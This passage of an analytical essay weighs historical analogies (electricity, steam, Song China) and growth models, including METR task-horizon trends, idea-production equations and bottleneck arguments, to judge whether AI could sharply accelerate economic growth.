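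| View of AI | Weight on general-purpose technologies | Weight on great transitions | Weight on overhyped inventions | Chance of a lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably another electricity | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Probably another Industrial Revolution | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 57% |
| Probably overhyped | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 9% |

People holding these three views could agree on every historical fact and still give answers between 9% and 57%, because the weights are judgements about what AI is and do not come from the historical record.

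The counts are also uncertain because they depend on which technologies qualify as general-purpose. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complain that other scholars' lists of these technologies have grown so long that the concept "may be getting out of hand". The entries they mention include the waterwheel, railways, lasers, mass production and chemical engineering. Twelve technologies without a doubling would give 1/14, or 7%, instead of 20%. The estimate is this sensitive because Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases to only three real ones.

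A worse problem with the 75% figure is that historians call farming and industry great transitions because growth rose so much afterwards, so every case in a class defined this way was bound to show faster growth. A fair class would also include the surges that looked promising and then faded.

### Electricity and the factory

Electricity is the analogy that economists have studied most closely. In the late 1980s they were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while measured productivity grew slowly. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that people could have made the same complaint in 1900 about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

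The first central power station in the United States opened in Manhattan in 1882. *Electric Power* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 2012) reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. David and Wright put electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth accelerated even later. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

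The delay came mostly from the need for new buildings. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central engine through heavy overhead shafts and belts. At first, manufacturers kept this layout and used electric motors to turn sections of the shafting, with each section driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and replacing one that still worked seldom paid. Cheaper power from regional utilities after about 1914 and good conditions for investment in the 1920s made rebuilding pay more often.

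Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Firms hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers, and the growing number of high-school graduates suited the new factories. Britain shows how much these other conditions mattered. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's, but annual TFP growth in British manufacturing had risen only from 0.6% before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Using the American surge to predict the effects of a new technology therefore assumes that the surge's other causes will also be present.

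The surge was also brief. TFP growth in American manufacturing fell back to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. Even in the 1920s, TFP rose by only 22% in the private economy as a whole, compared with 76% in manufacturing. This helps to explain how electricity could transform factories without lifting long-run income growth above 2%.

David and Wright think the precedent of electricity is a reason not to give up on computers yet over weak productivity figures, but that it doesn't justify predicting that a surge must come, or when. Given the precedent, weak early figures are weaker evidence against high hopes for a technology, but they still aren't evidence for those hopes. People who cite electricity to explain AI's modest effect on productivity so far often miss this.

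Even so, events after 1989 fit David's analogy. Growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001, and ICT can account for all of the increase. By the 2010s growth had fallen back to about 1.5%, so the computer surge, like the electrical one, was both late and temporary. This is a success for reasoning by analogy, though it is only one case.

### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

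Steam took even longer. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates steam's direct contribution to British labour productivity. It multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned, then adds the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the engines earned about 2.2% of national income, so the extra engines contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Cheaper power added another 0.05 points. The totals below also include railways.

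| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, so the peak came about 80 years later, compared with about 40 years for electricity in America. Water power remained cheap in many places, and in 1830 steam had only just caught up with it. High-pressure engines, which burned far less coal, were not economical in textile mills until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. As late as 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

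These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains from industry clustering in cities, which steam made possible. Crafts thinks these gains may have been important after 1850. The indirect benefits probably came late, as the direct ones did, so including them would strengthen the finding that steam mattered most after the Industrial Revolution was over. The figures also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested in something else.

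Steam is hard to place in a single reference class because it is both a standard example of a general-purpose technology with slow, modest effects and the emblem of the largest acceleration in recorded history. If steam contributed almost nothing before 1830, something else must have started the acceleration. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) locates the essence of the Industrial Revolution in "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run but did little for productivity in the short run. British TFP growth was about zero in 1760–80, 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% a year from then until 1873. Even someone with perfect statistics in 1800 would have had trouble noticing anything unusual.

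On this account, AI resembles electricity in the factory if it only makes existing work cheaper. It is closer to the Industrial Revolution if it permanently raises the productivity of inventors, which Crafts thinks it could do. However, Britain's new method of invention took decades to show up in the growth figures, so the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a sudden jump in growth.

Kishtainy points out that the lag before general-purpose technologies take effect has shortened from steam to electricity to ICT, and expects AI's effect to arrive faster still. That is a sensible adjustment, but it extrapolates from three cases.

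Historians also draw opposite lessons from the period about whether growth benefits ordinary people. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who finds that British wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Crafts denies that the period is a precedent for a general-purpose technology seriously harming workers' living standards. The two views are partly compatible. If wages stagnated when steam, the general-purpose technology of the period, was still too rare to affect the whole economy, it can hardly have been the main cause. But workers still suffered badly when new machines took over their trades. Hand-loom weavers, for example, prospered when mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, then became destitute after the power loom mechanised weaving.

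### Flourishing that faded

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone argues that economic historians were wrong to describe the pre-industrial world as stagnation interrupted by crises. Many societies had what he calls efflorescences, periods in which population, living standards, cities and technology advanced together. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. None of these led to a modern industrial economy, and a reference class of great transitions leaves them out.

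*Efflorescence in Tang-Song China* (Xu 2010) applies the idea to what may be the most striking case. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China had movable type, gunpowder weapons and a large coal-fired iron industry. Iron output per person had multiplied several times since the late Tang period. One estimate puts yearly trade in the capital, Kaifeng, at over £12 million in the late eleventh century, compared with less than £8.5 million for London's imports and exports in 1711. According to Broadberry and Zhai, income per person in Britain during the Song period was less than half that of the Kaifeng region. But the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain, some seven centuries later.

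Goldstone's explanation is that an efflorescence produces a set of practices that reinforce one another. People settle into these practices, which tend to become a source of inertia, and after that only a major social or political upheaval makes room for another burst of growth. Of all the historical arguments for stagnation, this one is the most relevant to AI, because it allows for an economy that gains enormously from AI and then stops changing. The mechanism resembles Frey's worry about institutions that fail to adapt.

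Historians disagree about whether this is what happened in China. Xu also lists misfortunes unrelated to inertia. The Yellow River changed course at the end of the twelfth century, invaders imposed their own economic policies, and the iron industry lost its main market when the Mongols took Kaifeng in 1233. Xu thinks these events probably explain much of the economic decline, but adds that growing cultural uniformity after the Song made new breakthroughs less likely.

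The historian Mark Elvin argued that China fell into a "high-level equilibrium trap", in which farming had become about as productive as traditional methods allowed and population growth made labour so cheap that people had little reason to invent machines to replace it. Wen, in *Why Was China Trapped in an Agrarian Society?*, objects that the timing is the reverse of what this theory predicts. The Song dynasty flourished even though it lost much of its farmland to invaders while its population peaked. Later dynasties had more land per person, which Wen thinks drew people back into farming and away from cities and trade.

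Part of the dispute is about whether there was a fade at all. In *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?*, the historian Li Bozhong estimates that the population of Jiangnan, the rich region around the lower Yangzi, was about 8 million in the late Song, 10 million under the Mongols and 9 million in the early Ming dynasty that followed. This does not look like a collapse, and Li concludes that the supposed turning point does not hold up under close scrutiny.

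Estimates of national income disagree about when Chinese incomes fell. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), Broadberry, Guan and Li find that income per person stayed high under both the Northern Song and the Ming and fell mainly under the Qing, centuries after the Song. By 1840 it was about 70% of its level in 980. Solar, in *China's GDP*, considers their series for government spending implausible, and his corrections lower income by up to a third, mainly in the Ming period. His corrected estimates have two peaks, one under the Song and another around 1700. If the second peak is real, China recovered after the Song efflorescence faded.

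The lesson for AI depends on which explanation is right. If invasion and floods ended the Song boom, the case shows that prosperity is vulnerable to disaster, which is true regardless of AI's effects. If inertia ended it, the case supports Goldstone's mechanism. If Li is right, there was no sudden end to explain.

Even with these doubts, including efflorescences corrects the bias in the class of great transitions. The new class contains the Industrial Revolution, medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age, Song China and Qing China. It excludes farming because failed starts at farming would have left few traces. One of these five surges became lasting growth, so Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 29%, instead of 75%. In the earlier table, the estimate for the person who expects another Industrial Revolution drops from 57% to 24%. The new figure is no more trustworthy than the old one, because another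 historian could compile a different list of surges, but the size of the drop shows how much the 75% depended on leaving out the failures.

Goldstone would probably resist using efflorescences to predict the end of modern growth. He thinks growth since 1800 differs in kind because it combines fossil-fuel engines, experimental science, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs trained in both mechanics and experiment. Science keeps producing new practices, which might prevent old ones from becoming entrenched. But modern growth is only about two centuries old and has not yet lasted as long as the Song dynasty, which spanned more than three.

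### Does AI belong in any past class?

Steam engines and dynamos replaced muscle, and computers replaced routine calculation, but people still had to think of what to do next. A technology that does intellectual work could take over that job too. Earlier technologies eventually created new tasks for people, such as engineering and software design. If machines can also do the new tasks, technology may stop creating tasks for people, and forecasts based on earlier technologies would then be wrong, however many cases they included.

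Kishtainy raises this objection and partially answers it by arguing that even machines that could improve themselves would not automatically produce limitless economic growth, because so much of the economy is physical. They would still have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and comforting toddlers. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether an economy is approaching such a takeoff and found most of the conditions far from met. This is a good argument against assuming that a jump in AI's abilities means an equal jump in output, but it depends on physical work remaining hard to automate, which no historical analogy can establish.

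Researchers disagree about how to classify AI. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, think people were too quick to call it a general-purpose technology. They propose treating it as a "large technical system", historians' term for things like power grids, whose many parts have to develop together. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and that such technologies usually transform societies gradually and unevenly. He also argues that AI could turn out to be a revolutionary technology.

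Garfinkel's two answers need not conflict, because different questions call for different reference classes. Electricity may be a good guide to how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool, even if it is a bad guide to what happens when the tool can do research. The novelty of AI is therefore a stronger objection to some uses of history than to others. It also does not favour any particular trajectory, because anyone who rejects every precedent for slow change on the grounds that AI is new must also reject the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for fast change.

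Each historical episode is only one case of what happened to growth, but it contains many observations of how a technology worked. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of American manufacturing industries in the 1920s. The productivity of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more. These comparisons are decent evidence that electrification raised productivity across manufacturing, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance that the next general-purpose technology will double growth.

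Historical analogies are more useful for identifying possible mechanisms than for estimating probabilities. David and Wright take roughly this view. They see "considerable heuristic value" in comparing dynamos with computers but distrust forecasts based on the comparison. The precedent of electrification suggests that firms may gain more by rebuilding their work around AI than by adding it to existing routines. Researchers can test this without first deciding which class of technologies AI belongs to.

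## Extending trends and modelling growth

Historical analogies rarely yield a probability that both sides trust, so many forecasters use quantitative methods. Some extend a measured trend, such as income or the length of tasks that AI can do. Others write equations for what makes technology grow and use them to project future growth.

### Three curves that start alike

Let *x* be any measure of technology or income and *r* its growth rate at the start. Forecasters mostly choose among three curves:

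- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: $dx/dt = rx$, so $x = x_0e^{rt}$.
- Logistic growth follows an S-curve. It starts like an exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling *K*: $dy/dt = ry(1-y/K)$.
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with *x* itself. In the simplest case, $dx/dt = cx^2$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

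Steady growth is exponential, stagnation looks like the top of a logistic curve, and accelerating growth in its extreme form is hyperbolic. A hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time, which no real economy can do, so it can only describe the approach to some limit.

Early data can't separate the first two curves. If both start at $x_0$, the solution of the logistic equation is

$$y=\frac{Kx_0e^{rt}}{K+x_0(e^{rt}-1)}$$

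Since $x_0e^{rt}$ is just the exponential value *x*, dividing by *x* gives

$$\frac{y}{x}=\frac{1}{1+(x-x_0)/K}$$

If the starting value is tiny, the logistic curve is only 9% below the exponential when the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling *K*, because the ratio between them is 1/1.1. At a hundredth of the ceiling, the gap is 1%. Measurement errors of 10% or 20% would hide these differences. Forecasters also have to estimate *r* from the same data, and an exponential with a slightly lower *r* closes most of the gap. The two curves are easy to tell apart once the exponential reaches *K*, because the logistic is then only half as high, but by then the slowdown is obvious without any mathematics.

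Exponential and hyperbolic growth are also hard to tell apart. In the simplest hyperbolic case, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. An economy on such a path would grow at 2% a year 50 years before that point, and at 2.5% ten years later. Ordinary booms and recessions change growth by more than that half a percentage point.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a more direct test. It estimates the percentage by which yearly improvement in capability rises when capability rises by 1%. This value is exactly 1 for exponential growth. If it stays above 1, growth is runaway, provided that physical limits such as memory and electric power do not constrain it. For a logistic curve, the value is below 1 from the start, but it is still 0.89 when capability reaches a tenth of its ceiling, so early logistic growth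 is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. The test also requires estimating capability's rate of change, which is noisier than the already noisy capability data.

### Adams, Kurzweil and Modis

The historian Henry Adams was extending accelerating curves in 1904. Fisher and Severini describe how he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later applied it to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". He calculated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That trend was a poor guide to the next 120 years. Twelve more doublings would have multiplied the power about 4,000 times by 2020, but world coal output rose only about tenfold, and better engines cannot make up a gap of that size.

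Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new technology with a steeper curve then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He concludes that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. Modis replies that anything subject to competition runs into limits or diminishing returns, so the whole cascade is probably the first half of one larger S-curve.

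Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That is a disagreement about *K*, which early data hardly constrain. Kurzweil's cascade also needs a new technology to arrive each time before the current one fades. This has happened before, but that doesn't guarantee a successor to today's chips.

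Modis's own forecasts have the same weakness. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use it, and the figure is still rising. This should have been a favourable case for an S-curve, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%. Modis called the forecast notional and recognised that later data could change it. But anyone who relied on it would have planned for about 28% of people to stay offline, more than three times the actual figure of about 8%.

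### The length of tasks that AI can do

The most cited trend in the current debate comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human completion time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

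The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

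METR tested other curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not fit a logistic curve because the data show no slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both reasons are sound, but they support the exponential only as a description of the past. The ratio above shows that the data would look almost identical if growth had a ceiling at ten times today's horizon.

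Part of the shortening in doubling times, which might suggest hyperbolic growth after all, comes from how time horizons are measured. When METR revised its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon METR puts at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it puts at an hour, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may be an artefact. This can't explain fast doubling at horizons of many hours, where Fithian finds no such flattening in difficulty.

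A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, AI will reach that length in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of 196 days per doubling, it will take until early 2030. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the 2028 date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks.

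In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra used this trend to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast. The match may be partly luck, because the 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks and the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

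None of this shows when AI will do a year's worth of ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. The research group Epoch AI also found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are similarly easy to check. METR's November update added a few tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations good enough to use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models are improving at this too. The best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend to.

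*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A fixed gap of that size would only delay the trend, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work is on a slower trend. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from other benchmarks, and the companies define a task differently. Even a perfect forecast of task length could not be used to predict GDP without a model that connects the two.

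### The production of ideas

Growth models usually include an equation for how research adds to technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and *dA/dt* is how much it rises in a year. *S* is research effort, such as the number of scientists, and θ is a constant for how efficient research is overall. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort increases the output of new ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. A positive φ means that existing technology makes new discoveries easier, as computers do for chemists, and a negative φ means that new discoveries get harder because researchers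 have already made the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g=\theta S^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$$

If research effort stays constant, growth depends on φ. When φ is below 1, *g* falls towards zero as *A* rises. When φ is exactly 1, *g* stays constant. When φ is above 1, each advance speeds up the next and *g* rises without limit.

Research effort has not stayed constant, however. Suppose it grows at a rate *n*. For *g* to hold steady, the boost from extra effort, λ*n*, must exactly offset the drag from harder problems, (1 − φ)*g*. Steady growth therefore settles at

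$$g=\frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

With φ below 1, this economy can grow at 2% for as long as it keeps adding researchers. If the number of researchers levels off, the economy stagnates.

The best evidence on this equation is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the research effort behind it, and found that it halves about every 13 years. It has fallen in farming and cancer research as well as in computing, where keeping up Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini read the trend as a serious problem for transformationalists. The trend shows that growth needs ever more research effort, but not that growth must stop, since effort has so far increased to match.

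### When AI adds to research effort

The number of human researchers depends on population and education. AI could break that limit, because better technology would itself supply more research effort. Let *S* rise in proportion to $A^{\psi}$, where ψ is the strength of this feedback. Substituting into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda\psi+\phi}$$

Growth now explodes if λψ + φ is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and slows if it is below 1. Explosive growth therefore requires ψ to exceed (1 − φ)/λ. This threshold equals *n/g* in the formula for steady growth, where *n* is the growth rate of research effort and *g* is the growth rate of technology. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past data without knowing λ or φ.

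For the whole economy, research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by 5.3% a year, so research effort must have grown by about 5.3% a year to keep growth steady. If TFP grew by 1.7% a year, the threshold is 5.3/1.7, or about 3.1, which means each doubling of technology would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold to set off an explosion. For computer chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over some four decades, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year, so the threshold is only 0.2. A feedback far too weak to make the whole economy explode could easily be strong enough in a field like chips. Part of the dispute about an "intelligence explosion" is about whether AI research resembles chip design, and whether a takeoff in AI research would spread to everything else.

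There is now some evidence of feedback inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Because of that figure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its forecasts of automated AI research to 2027.

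This is much more probable if ψ is well above zero than if AI contributes nothing to research, but it does not show that ψ is above the threshold. If the speed doubles once and then holds, growth is still exponential, with a shorter doubling time. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising as the models improve. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The public figures also rely on an index built from benchmarks, and twice as many index points a year need not mean twice as much growth in *A*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research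 has many potential bottlenecks.

A second feedback runs through the whole economy. If machines can do research and most other work, people can invest part of each year's output in more machines, which do more research and produce more output. Let α be the share of production that comes from machines, with the remaining 1 − α coming from inputs that investment can't multiply, such as human labour and land. If research effort grows in line with the stock of machines, growth explodes when

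$$1-\alpha<\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

With the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, the right side is about 0.32. Human labour alone earns well over half of income in rich countries, so today's economy is far from meeting the condition. But if AI and robots took over nearly all work, growth could explode even if ideas kept getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' finding is therefore a strong argument against explosive growth from modest automation, but a weak one if automation is full.

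### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

That calculation holds the shares of machines and people fixed, which leaves out the skeptics' main argument. If machines make their own part of the work very cheap, the rest becomes the bottleneck. How badly depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work when human work becomes 1% dearer by comparison. A standard formula for output with machine work *X* and human work *H* is

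$$Y=\left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Let *X*, *H* and *Y* all start at 1, then let machine work multiply while human work stays the same. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of *X* and *H*.

| σ | Output with 10 times the machine work | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Machines' share of income with 10 times |
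|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 76% |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of machine work can more than double output. The ceiling depends on how much of the work remains human. If human tasks had a weight of 5% in the formula instead of 50%, the ceiling would be 20 times the starting output. The economy could then grow very fast for decades before the bottleneck stopped it.

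A low σ does not rule out an explosion if machines eventually learn the remaining tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which tasks complement one another, as they do when σ is low, but machines get better at each task as data accumulates, until they can replace people in it completely. In the model, data or capital alone produces only finite growth. When both accumulate, each increases the other, and output becomes infinite in finite time even if the returns to data diminish steeply. The result depends on machines being able to learn every task from data, which skeptics doubt for work such as management.

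### Why the estimates differ so much

Acemoglu's estimate for AI, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), does not use the idea-production equation at all. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take on within ten years by the average saving on each:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
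3. AI will cut the total cost of each of these tasks by about 14%.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives about 0.66% more TFP after ten years, or roughly 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is higher because they assume more tasks and larger savings. They add that the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas, as Karger and colleagues note. The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If firms used AI for half of all tasks with the same 14% saving, TFP would rise by about 7% over the decade and then stop rising.

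Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, finds it plausible that world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Davidson argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth sped up until richer families began having fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. AI that can replace workers would restore it, because an economy can use its extra output to build more AI.

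Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar case in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu |
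|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Ten years | To 2100 |
| Work that AI takes over | About 5% of tasks | Nearly all of it |
| Supply of labour | Grows with population | Grows with investment in AI |
| Effect of AI on research | Left out | Speeds up innovation |

The first two assumptions account for most of the gap. Someone could believe that AI will add 0.07 points a year until 2034 and also that, if AI learns to do almost everything, explosive growth has a 50% chance of happening by 2100. The estimates conflict only when people treat Acemoglu's as a forecast for the whole century or ignore the condition in Erdil and Besiroglu's.

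Acemoglu's inputs have become dated since 2024 because researchers rated tasks by what GPT-4-era models could do or might soon do with extra software. Longer task horizons are a reason to raise the 20% figure. They are weaker evidence about the other two inputs, since a firm that can use AI for a task may still find checking the results too expensive. METR's findings at Anthropic bear on the assumption in the last row and are a reason to include research in forecasts that run beyond a few years.

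Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from what companies are spending rather than from a forecast of what AI can do. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. For the spending to make sense, a successful AI boom would have to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That is the gain investors need, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before. It is also a gain in only one sector, so the effect on the whole economy again depends on bottlenecks.

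### What economists have measured and what they assume

Few of the quantities that decide between these models come from data on AI.

| Quantity | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| (1 − φ)/λ, the threshold for an explosion | Measured in past research: about 3 for the economy, 0.2 for chips |
| λ and φ separately | Mostly assumed, because steady growth reveals only their ratio |
| ψ, the feedback from AI to research effort | Assumed; METR's estimate for one company bears on it |
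| σ between capital and labour | Measured for past machines |
| σ between AI and the work it can't do | Assumed |
| Share of tasks worth automating in ten years | Estimated from ratings of tasks and a few studies of costs |
| Whether AI will do nearly all work | Assumed |

Michael Knoblach and colleagues (2020) reviewed US estimates and put σ between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, which favours the bottleneck argument. But those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. If future AI can run machines by itself, the old value may not apply, and nobody can measure the new one until such AI is in use. The threshold of 3 depends on the same kind of assumption, since it is based on research done by people.

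### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus designed his tests to detect an approaching explosion without knowing these values in advance. In Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the crucial question is how easily information and computing can replace conventional inputs. If they replace them easily, certain trends should appear in ordinary statistics well before growth takes off. His indicators include:

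- capital substituting readily for labour, meaning σ above 1
- faster and faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income going to owners of capital
- a rising amount of capital for each unit of output
- a rising share of information technology in total capital.

The capital share is informative because the same increase in machine work moves it in opposite directions under the two views, which is rare among the evidence in this debate. In the table of outputs above, a tenfold increase in machine work raises machines' share of income from 50% to 76% if σ is 2, but lowers it to 9% if σ is 0.5. As an economy approaches Nordhaus's singularity, the share should rise towards 100%. Productivity growth was one of the tests that came out negative, since it was slowing when it should have been speeding up.

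The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned the idea into a monthly tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which had found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 2026. It follows several indicators because any one of them can mislead. For example, the capital share could rise because a few AI companies made large profits, even if machines had replaced almost no workers elsewhere.

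Estimates of productivity growth differ even for a single year. Fortune (2026) reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. *The Economist*, in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated 1.9%, just under the long-run average. Only the first figure would count towards passing Nordhaus's productivity test. Better data may settle which is right, but on the simplest hyperbolic path growth would rise from 2% to only about 2.04% in the first year, a change far smaller than the gap between the two estimates.

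## What present-day measurements can show about the long run

Growth statistics are too noisy to reveal a slow change in trajectory, so much of the argument about AI relies on smaller-scale measurements. Researchers can count the topics scientists study, compare stories written with and without a chatbot, or score diagnoses. The results are often clear, but a result about a few hundred writers or patients does not establish what will happen over the coming decades.

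### Five steps from a study to the long run

For a measured effect to support a long-run claim, five things have to be true:

1. The effect is real, meaning that AI caused it and that it does not come from chance or a faulty measure.
2. It holds outside the study, with other people, tasks and AI systems.
3. It survives adaptation, as people change how they use AI and developers change the AI.
4. It adds up. Effects on individuals can cancel out, or move activity from one place to another, and leave society as a whole unchanged.
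5. It persists for decades.

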